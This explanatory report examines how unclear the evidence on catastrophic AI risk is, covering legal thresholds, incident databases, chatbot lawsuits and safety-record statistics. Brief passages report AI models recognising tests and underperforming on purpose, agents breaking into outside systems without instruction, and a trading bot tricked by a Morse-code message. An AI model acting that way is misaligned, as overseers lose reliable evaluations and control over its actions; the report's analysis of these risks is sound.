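# Why the evidence on catastrophic AI risk is unclear, and what that means for policy

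## Catastrophic risk, evidence and the choice between acting early and waiting

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that an AI system will cause, or help people to cause, an event with mass deaths or very large economic damage. The most extreme case is human extinction. No AI failure has clearly caused a catastrophe so far, so arguments for and against strict rules on AI rest mostly on tests, laboratory demonstrations, lesser incidents and forecasts. People who read the same material come to opposite conclusions about what governments should do.

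### How large a catastrophe has to be

There is no agreed threshold for calling a risk "catastrophic", but legislators have had to pick one. In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called it the first US law on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

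The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. An incident of this kind that seriously injured 51 people would meet the test even if nobody died. If a flawed medical model contributed to 60 deaths in different hospitals over a year, that would arguably fail the test, because the deaths did not result from a single incident or from any of the listed conduct.

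The science of AI gives no reason to prefer a threshold of 50 people to one of 100, and the number changed during drafting. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill recorded a threshold of more than 100 people. New York's legislators made the same change to their own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave the act's threshold as 100 or more people or at least $1 billion. The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the amended figures matched California's. The nearest term to "catastrophic risk" in the European Union's AI Act is "systemic risk", which covers "risks of large-scale harm" from general-purpose models.

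Human extinction would harm more than 100 million times as many people as the 51 injuries that would meet California's threshold. Evidence about the risk of one may be irrelevant to the risk of the other. A cyberattack on a hospital network might cross the threshold using methods that criminals already use, whereas extinction would require a chain of events, no part of which anyone has observed.

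### Misuse, loss of control and disruption

Researchers usually discuss three routes to a catastrophe, including misuse and loss of control. In misuse, an AI system makes it easier for a person to do deliberate harm, e.g. by helping a novice prepare a pathogen. Loss of control can occur without anyone intending harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. From research published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

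The remaining route is wide social or economic disruption, which could happen without any system attacking anyone. Automation might remove jobs faster than economies create them. Hospitals, banks and schools might also come to depend on the same few models, so a fault in one model would affect every service that runs on it. California's legislators named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in the findings that open SB 53. Their definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident, so it excludes a slow economic upheaval. People who disagree about "catastrophic AI risk" may just be thinking of different routes.

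### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence of a risk is a record of the harm happening. There is plenty of it for road accidents, where insurers can count the deaths. Indirect evidence is anything else from which people infer a future harm, such as tests, experiments, lesser incidents, analogies with other technologies, and forecasts. The same evidence can be direct or indirect, depending on the harm under discussion. A police file on a criminal who used a chatbot to write malicious code is direct evidence of AI-assisted crime, but only indirect evidence of an AI-assisted attack that does $1 billion of damage.

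The mix of evidence differs by risk and changes over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested, drew on the first edition of the international report to sort the risks into two groups. The evidence was clear for scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and privacy violations, and growing but unclear for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large labour-market effects. A year after that first edition, Bengio and colleagues counted cybersecurity among the areas with robust empirical evidence, as AI companies had by then reported criminals and state-linked groups using AI in their operations. For risks from future capabilities, the evidence still came from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The evidence on hacking became stronger because attackers had started using AI. The problem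 with direct evidence is that it becomes available only once the harm has begun.

Indirect evidence can be conclusive. Bommasani and colleagues observe that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. But physicists can predict the explosion from a theory that many other experiments have confirmed, and forecasts about AI have weaker support. Bommasani and colleagues call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature, and developers cannot always predict what a new model will do before they train it. Without a well-tested theory, people have to judge how much each observation should change their view of the risk.

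### Weighing an observation

The likelihood ratio gives a way to answer. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose that someone wonders whether a neighbour has gone on holiday, and sees at nine in the evening that the neighbour's windows are dark. If the neighbour is away, dark windows at that hour are perhaps 90% likely. If the neighbour is not on holiday they are perhaps 30% likely, since people go out or go to bed early. The ratio is 90 ÷ 30 = 3. The rule for changing one's mind is then:

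odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Someone who started with odds of 1 to 4 on a holiday (a 20% chance) should move to odds of 3 to 4 (about 43%) after seeing the dark windows. The windows are evidence of a holiday, but a holiday is still less likely than not.

Dark windows at three in the morning are almost certain whether the neighbour is in Spain or asleep upstairs, so the ratio is close to 1 and seeing them should change belief very little. An observation that fits a hypothesis perfectly is no evidence for it if it fits the rival equally well. Multiplying the ratios of two observations is valid only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis, so a second passer-by's report of the same dark windows adds nothing.

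### The evidence dilemma

A government with mostly indirect evidence can act on it or wait for more. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The first edition of their report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, described the danger of early action more mildly, as measures that turn out "ineffective or unnecessary", and the danger of delay more starkly, since a sudden leap in capabilities might make mitigation impossible.

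The international report owes its standing to the way governments set it up. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned the series. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its advisory panel had members nominated by 29 countries, including China but not the United States, and by the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The writers had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations.

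The United Nations (UN) has since created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Member states appointed its 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The experts serve in a personal capacity, may not examine military uses of AI, and do not prescribe policy.

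The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) restated the dilemma in July 2026. In its version, policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but by the time that evidence exists, it might be too late to make them. This version emphasises the danger of waiting, and mentions the drawback of a premature rule only as a decision made with "insufficient scientific grounding". The panel still judged the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027.

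The two documents are not independent findings. Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the panel behind the second. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the first and sit on the panel, whose members cite the 2026 report when they set out the dilemma. The General Assembly vote gave the argument wider political backing but did not confirm it.

### Why the evidence lags

Leading AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A study that takes a year to design, run and publish will often describe systems that people have stopped using. Rules can also become outdated. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but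 developers also obtain large gains by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. The state's legislators anticipated part of this problem and directed its Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year.

AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. They know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models scored on internal tests. They also have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues grant that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but the secrecy limits the available evidence whatever the motive. As the United Nations panel notes, government experts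 mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, with no standard independent assessment like those for medicines and aircraft. A good result that a company chose to publish deserves less weight than the same result from a test it had to report, because a selective company would have found something good to publish even if its other results were bad.

Tests before release do not reliably predict how an AI system behaves in use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use,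 and in experiments some have performed below their ability. If a model recognises that it is being tested, a clean result does not show that it is safe, because a dangerous model could produce the same result.

The errors go in both directions, so a fixed margin of safety cannot correct for them. Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system will be in real work, while a dangerous ability can look absent if a model performs below its full capacity in testing.

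Waiting helps with only some of these problems. Researchers may well build better tests, but waiting alone will not give them access to company records, and their studies will still lag behind the newest systems. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should adopt policies that generate evidence, including disclosure and the reporting of harmful events. Such policies make the choice between acting and waiting less stark, although they also have drawbacks and someone has to show that they work.

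### What an argument for a rule has to establish

Even strong evidence of a risk does not justify any particular rule. The argument has to establish how large the risk is, how much the measure would reduce it, and what the measure would cost. Let *p* be the yearly probability of the harm without the measure, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the fraction of the probability that the measure removes, and *C* the measure's yearly cost. On a simple reckoning of averages, the measure is worth having when

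*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

In a hypothetical example, a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million a year, so a rule that removes a tenth of the risk is worth $1 million a year. If the loss is $1 trillion instead, the same rule is worth $1 billion a year. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about a rule because they have different catastrophes in mind. If *r* is zero, the rule is worth nothing, however large the loss.

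The evidence on *r* is also thin, though public argument focuses on *p* and *L*. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well current practices for managing AI risk work in the real world. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and concluded that their real effects are rarely measured.

*C* is no easier to estimate. It includes the work of complying with a rule and the benefits that the rule delays or prevents. AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness. If a rule were broad enough to delay such tools, some patients would lose their sight. The effect on a whole economy is even harder to judge. The United Nations panel could not say with confidence whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains across an economy, so a government that slows AI cannot be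 sure how much growth it is giving up.

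## Deaths and damage attributed to AI so far

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Attribution means deciding how far an AI system, rather than people or circumstances, caused a harm. The number of deaths that people attribute to AI depends heavily on how strict their standard for attribution is.

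The loosest standard for attributing harm to AI requires only that AI was present. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive built mainly from press reports, has an entry on the killing of doctoral students from the University of South Florida in April 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists this entry with 147 others. According to the entry, someone reportedly asked the chatbot ChatGPT about concealment before and after the killings. The answers may have helped the killer, but nothing in the entry's title suggests that the students would have lived if ChatGPT had not been used.

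A stricter standard is that AI contributed to the harm by making it more likely or more severe. According to Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026, a navigation system in Washington state reportedly routed a double-decker bus to a low bridge in January 2026, and seven people were hurt. The strictest standard is that the harm would not have happened without AI, which lawyers call the "but for" test. The navigation system might pass this test in the bus crash, but so might the driver's decision to follow the route, because the test identifies necessary conditions without dividing responsibility among them.

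*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) examined more than 200 entries in the database and counted a harm as AI harm only if it was directly linked to the system's behaviour. This criterion excludes cases where an AI system was merely present, but it doesn't specify how much the system must have contributed to the harm.

Attributing deaths to AI also requires agreement on what "without AI" means. Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The failure may have caused many deaths compared with a system that worked, but none compared with having no alert system.

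### Suicides after chatbot use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. After he died by suicide, his parents sued its developer, OpenAI, in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT was defective and had given him detailed suicide instructions. OpenAI replied in court that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT" and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

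According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI also argued that Raine broke its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about suicide. It cited his own messages, in which he described suicidal thoughts from the age of 11 and cries for help that people around him had ignored. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used the chatbot in the way its makers programmed it to act. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the family had quoted selectively from the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders could not check either account against them at the time.

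Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. But its replies may still have made a difference, since someone already at risk may be the most easily influenced. ChatGPT referred him to help, but it may still have harmed him if its other replies worked against those referrals. Even if his parents prove that some replies were dangerous, they still have to show that different replies would have saved him.

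No trial had tested these arguments by the summer of 2026. In February the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raine case to 11 others and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) noted that five of the eight cases in the original motion concerned deaths, and that the people who died were aged 16 to 48. At a hearing in July the judge was just beginning to plan the litigation, which could last years. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported about two dozen suits, with plaintiffs' lawyers expecting 50 or more.

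The courts may never settle what caused the deaths. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that product liability law covers products and not services, and that OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service". If a judge accepted that description, OpenAI could defeat the product liability claims without anyone deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. In October 2026, OpenAI made a similar argument to a federal court about the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It said that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026).

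The other cases differ in how well they rule out other explanations. Mathias Habib, who died at 15, had no history of mental health problems, and police found no family or emotional cause, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family. If that account is right, his death lacks one obvious alternative explanation, although people who never use chatbots also die by suicide without known warning signs.

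The alleged mechanism in the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, is physical. Her parents say that ChatGPT designed a 25-day plan for coming off her seizure medicine, and that after her death the level of the medicine in her body was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also occur in patients who take their medicine. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* noted that the allegations are unproven and contested. Still, a blood level is easier to measure than a chatbot's influence on someone's state of mind.

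One case can also raise two causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside one brought on his mother's behalf, without deciding whether ChatGPT caused either death. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quoted the judge's reasoning that whether the chatbot caused her death and whether it caused his are not necessarily the same question.

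Even if juries decided every lawsuit correctly, the verdicts would not show the total effect of chatbots on suicide. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, close to the global average, a population of that size would have about 70,000 suicides a year even without chatbots. Many people will therefore die by suicide after using ChatGPT whether or not it is dangerous. If chatbots raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be about 700 more or fewer deaths a year. Nobody could tell from individual histories which deaths chatbots had caused or which people they had saved, and court records would not include the people saved.

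### Crashes involving driver assistance and driverless cars

Driver-assistance software leaves a person in charge of the car, so a crash can be the fault of the software, the driver or both. After a fatal crash at a home in Texas, a Tesla driver reportedly said that the driver-assistance mode was on. Drivers have a motive to say so, but the car's data could show whether it was true. If it was, investigators would still need to know what the software did, whether the driver had overridden it and whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash.

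A driverless car has no driver who could share responsibility for a crash. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a Hellobike robotaxi that struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China, and two Waymo robotaxis that allegedly contributed to a cyclist's injury in San Francisco. Another Waymo reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Attributing a death to that delay would require showing that a patient would have lived if the ambulance had arrived sooner. Of the 18 entries on physical systems, which also include delivery robots and surgical equipment, only the one on the Texas crash mentions a fatal accident in its title.

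A list of crashes also leaves out the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same journeys. Suppose human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate, and driverless cars cover a billion miles with five deaths. An incident database would show five deaths involving AI, but human drivers would have caused about ten over the same distance, so the cars would have saved about five lives on balance.

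### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the opening attack of the war on Iran, the US military bombed an elementary school in Minab. Reason's *AI Is Already Killing People—and Governments Are To Blame* (Petti, 2026) reported 150 deaths, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that about 120 children were killed. The building had once belonged to the Iranian navy. American forces had used an AI system to help select more than 1,000 targets, and some journalists at first suspected that the system had chosen the school.

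Later leaks pointed towards human negligence, including warnings that officials ignored. The officials Newsweek cited also blamed outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, which supplies the targeting system and has an obvious interest in defending it, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

These accounts differ in how far the strike can be attributed to AI. If an old record still listed the building as a naval site, analysts working by hand could have made the same mistake, and AI was merely present. If the military could attack so many targets in a day only because software proposed them, and officers therefore had less time to check each one, AI contributed even if it worked as designed. The strike would pass the "but for" test only if a slower process would have spared the school, which the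 leaks do not establish.

Whether AI contributed to the strike matters because the death toll was at least twice California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The strike may fall outside the state's definition, because reports that officials ignored warnings suggest that the system had human oversight. But anyone who says that AI has never contributed to an event on this scale is making an assumption about an investigation that the Pentagon has not published.

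Deliberate military use also complicates the claim that AI has killed few people. In a documentary that Petti describes, Israeli intelligence officers testified that they used AI to surveil and kill Palestinians in Gaza, including civilians. The Israeli military denies the allegations. When a targeting system helps kill the people its operators chose, it has not failed, so a count of AI failures leaves those deaths out.

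### Losses from fraud and cyberattacks

Scams made up 27 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, the largest group. The individual losses named in their titles range from about $2,000 to about $1.11 million. In the smallest case, a man in Indore, India, reportedly lost the money to an imitation of a relative's voice. In the largest, the money was transferred after someone impersonated a company director. An elderly victim in Ontario lost nearly $1 million to a scam that used a deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation) of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney.

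The largest sum is $75 million, the reported proceeds of scam networks linked to 007TG, a purportedly AI-powered platform. Not all of that money should be attributed to AI, because the networks might have stolen much of it with ordinary messages and human callers. Even the full amount is less than a tenth of the $1 billion in California's definition, and it came from many frauds rather than a single incident. The entries do not add up to a worldwide total, because they include only cases that the press reported and the database then recorded.

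Losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks are harder still to estimate. The database has entries on ransomware driven by a language model, an extortion attempt against a company's cloud systems, and the theft of Mexican government data with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Of the 11 titles in its latest group on AI agents and cybersecurity, only one gives a sum, the $200,000 in digital tokens that a trading bot transferred after a user reportedly tricked it with a Morse code message. AI agents have also broken into outside systems without being told to. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over such a break-in (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

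Investigators often cannot tell which AI tool a criminal used. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) found that more than a third of the incidents reported since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. When a deepfake advertisement circulates on Facebook, journalists can name the platform but rarely the software that made the video. Simon Mylius, who works on incident tracking at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Booth in January 2026 to expect many more cyberattacks with significant total losses "in the very near future". The database entries contain too few figures to test this forecast.

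### How the databases collect and grade cases

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and from experts, and its editors combine news reports of the same event into one numbered entry. The numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Some entries concern near misses and others combine several related harms, so this is not a count of harmful events. The editors also archive accusations without deciding whether they are true, so a word such as "allegedly" in a title is significant.

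The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor that draws on a large news archive. In mid-September 2026 it listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The total is not a count of accidents, because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. For example, the monitor classed an article about the possible misuse of AI for espionage and cyberattacks as a hazard, with a machine-written note that no harm had occurred.

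The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to read the reports and grade each case. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, and five levels of severity from "negligible" to "catastrophic". One incident can receive high grades for several types of harm, so counts for different types overlap. The "negligible" level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so two people could report very different numbers of "negligible" incidents from the same data, depending on whether they count these.

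A pilot study from June 2026 gives some idea of how reliable the severity grades are. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on 10 incidents. They rated each incident for 10 types of harm (the scale has since grown), which produced 100 pairs of ratings. The researchers then calculated a standard measure of agreement, the quadratic weighted kappa:

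agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The measure squares the distance between two ratings, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. The reviewers scored 0.31, so their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. They scored 0.56 when they assigned the incidents to the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act.

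The 0.31 is uncertain, since it comes from two people and 10 incidents. It may also make the reviewers look more divided than they were. Most incidents cause only a few types of harm, so most of the 100 ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale. When ratings are clustered like that, a few large disagreements can lower the score sharply. But those disagreements would be about the serious harms, which are the ones that matter for catastrophic risk.

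The pilot mainly tested whether language models could do the grading. Several matched or beat the human score for severity, and MIT concluded that the method was viable, but the human score was only 0.31, a low standard to meet. The comparison also favoured the models because it used the ratings that reviewers agreed on after discussion, which were probably less erratic than either person's first attempt. Until a larger study gets better results, a chart of incidents by severity is at most a rough guide, because a modest rise in "severe" cases could come from how the reports were read.

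### Why the counts mislead

Reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. Reports involving malicious actors, particularly scammers and people spreading disinformation, rose eightfold from 2022. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the overall increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny. If the share of incidents that journalists cover and someone submits grew by half, the count would also grow by half, even if AI did no more harm than before.

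Editors' choices also affect the count. The database added 109 entries between February and April 2026 and 148 over the next three months. The later batch includes a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched back through the local press. He warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The OECD's monitor shows incidents falling as a share of all AI news, but more articles about new products would lower that share even if AI were no safer.

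The number of incidents can also rise while the risk per use falls. If twice as many people use chatbots and incidents rise by half, each user is less likely to suffer one, although more people are harmed in total. The databases don't record hours of use or miles driven, so they can't show the rate of incidents per use.

Other harms never enter the database. Journalists favour dramatic events, and Hoffmann warns that less dramatic harms, such as those from a system that works properly in an unsuitable setting, may be under-represented. Some harms have no date or identifiable victim, such as the effects of AI companions on human relationships, of over-reliance on AI in schools, or of job losses. If suicides rose slightly across hundreds of millions of users, the database would include only the few cases that led to a lawsuit or a news story, and the rest could not be told apart from other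 suicides in national statistics.

Press archives should be much better at recording large, sudden disasters. Reporters are unlikely to miss an explosion or an epidemic that kills hundreds of people, though they may miss AI's part in it. Only seven of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 have titles that link AI to a deadly attack, a suicide or a fatal crash, and in some of these, such as the Florida killings, AI may have made no difference. The record therefore supports the claim that AI failures have rarely killed many people at once, though the Minab case could change that. It gives far less support to any estimate of the total harm.

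## What the absence of a catastrophe can show

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in the four years since, no AI failure has clearly caused a catastrophe. That is some evidence that catastrophes are unlikely. Its strength depends on the risk in question and on whether the coming years will resemble the last four.

### The rule of three

Doctors face the same problem when no patient has yet reacted badly to a new treatment. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula to surgeons, known as the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit on its probability per case is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

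The rule comes from asking how high the probability could be before a clean record became surprising. If each case carries the same independent probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any higher probability would produce a clean record less than one time in 20, which is what excluding it "at 95% confidence" means. The chance that the true probability is lower also depends on what was plausible beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

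For four years without a catastrophe, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 catastrophes a year. Eypasch and colleagues reserve the formula for more than 30 cases, but it still works for four years if the result is treated as an average rate, which allows for more than one catastrophe in a year. At that rate, each year would have about a 53% chance of at least one catastrophe. The record therefore rules out an average of one catastrophe every 16 months, but not one every two years. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

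Counting conversations instead of years doesn't lower the bound on catastrophes per year. People have had billions of conversations with chatbots and none has ended in catastrophe, so the bound per conversation is minuscule. But people will also have billions of conversations next year. If use stays at its four-year average, multiplying the bound per conversation by the number of conversations gives 0.75 catastrophes a year again. If people have as many conversations next year as in the past four years combined, the bound rises to 3.

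Dividing a safety record into smaller units provides more evidence when the units fail separately, as nuclear reactors mostly do. An early study predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years of operation. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) counted three in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. Chatbots have no comparable record because hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so one flaw can affect many users.

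The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The known risk of the old agent was 0.15%, which makes 1.8% an unreasonable best guess. When Winkler and colleagues started from the old agent's risk and allowed for the new one being several times worse, their estimate after the 167 patients was 0.022%.

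The starting assumption matters even more when there are only a few cases. After four years without a catastrophe, two of the standard "neutral" assumptions that Winkler and colleagues describe would give a 17% or a 10% chance of one in the fifth. Neither assumption is credible here, because both start by treating a yearly chance above 50% as just as likely as one below it.

### Comparing two hypotheses

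A short record is easier to interpret when it is used to compare specific hypotheses. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% under hypothesis A and 20% under hypothesis B. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is then 0.99^4 ≈ 0.96 under A and 0.8^4 ≈ 0.41 under B, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favour of A. Someone who began with even odds should move to about 70:30 for A, but someone who began 90% sure of B should still be 79% sure of it.

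This is real but weak evidence. The ratio would reach 20 only after 14 years without a catastrophe. The record is even less useful for telling low probabilities apart. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, four years without a catastrophe are 99.6% likely, barely more than under A, where the chance is 1%. Yet a rule that prevents the harm is worth ten times as much if the chance is 1% than if it is 0.1%.

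The calculation also assumes that there have been no catastrophes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thoroughly people looked for the harm. Journalists may have missed AI's role in a disaster, and AI's role in the Minab school strike is still unsettled. If investigators concluded that AI had caused the strike, and someone counted it as a catastrophe, one event in four years would favour B by more than 10 to 1.

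### The Challenger launches

NASA flew the space shuttle 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch and all seven people on board died. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000.

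The successful flights did almost nothing to settle that disagreement. A run of 24 had a probability of 79% on the engineers' figure and almost 100% on the managers', so it was only 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right. The loss of Challenger was then 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on the managers'. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two of 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

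The early Shuttle flights were probably more dangerous than even the engineers thought. Benjamin and colleagues cite a retrospective NASA estimate that the first flight had a 1 in 12 chance of disaster. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. If the risk stayed at 1 in 12, NASA had about a 12% chance of completing 24 flights without a disaster, so it was lucky, but not astonishingly so.

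In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the Challenger space shuttle disaster to argue that waiting for direct evidence of harm could lead to an AI disaster. They write that the empirical evidence looked good until disaster struck. The launch record did look good, but the condition of the rocket boosters did not. According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, inspectors found heat damage to an O-ring, a rubber seal in a booster joint, after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The designers had expected no damage. As more damage appeared, NASA and its contractor raised the amount they considered acceptable.

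Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Challenger's managers let successful landings outweigh physical evidence of danger, so the case gives less support to acting on a fear that has no such evidence. The case is also famous because the shuttle exploded. Worries that come to nothing do not get a presidential commission to study them.

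### Changing systems and uses

The rule of three assumes that the risk is the same in every case, but the shuttle's risk was higher in cold weather, which stiffened the O-rings. The Rogers Commission found O-ring damage on three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below. The night before Challenger's final launch, managers compared only the flights with damage, which showed no pattern with temperature. Challenger then took off in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle, so most of the 24 previous successes provided little evidence about its risk.

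Much of the four-year record without a catastrophe comes from AI systems that were less capable than today's. The first version of ChatGPT answered questions in text, whereas AI agents now act on other computer systems and have broken into some of them. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is zero until AI systems reach some level of ability above today's, and 20% a year after that. Four years without a catastrophe would then have been certain, so they are no evidence against this hypothesis.

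Change can also make a technology safer. Benjamin and colleagues found that the failure rates of several rocket families halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each fault after it appeared. But Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk fell significantly only after events such as the two accidents. The risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the orbiter. The successful flights before that change could not have revealed the new risk.

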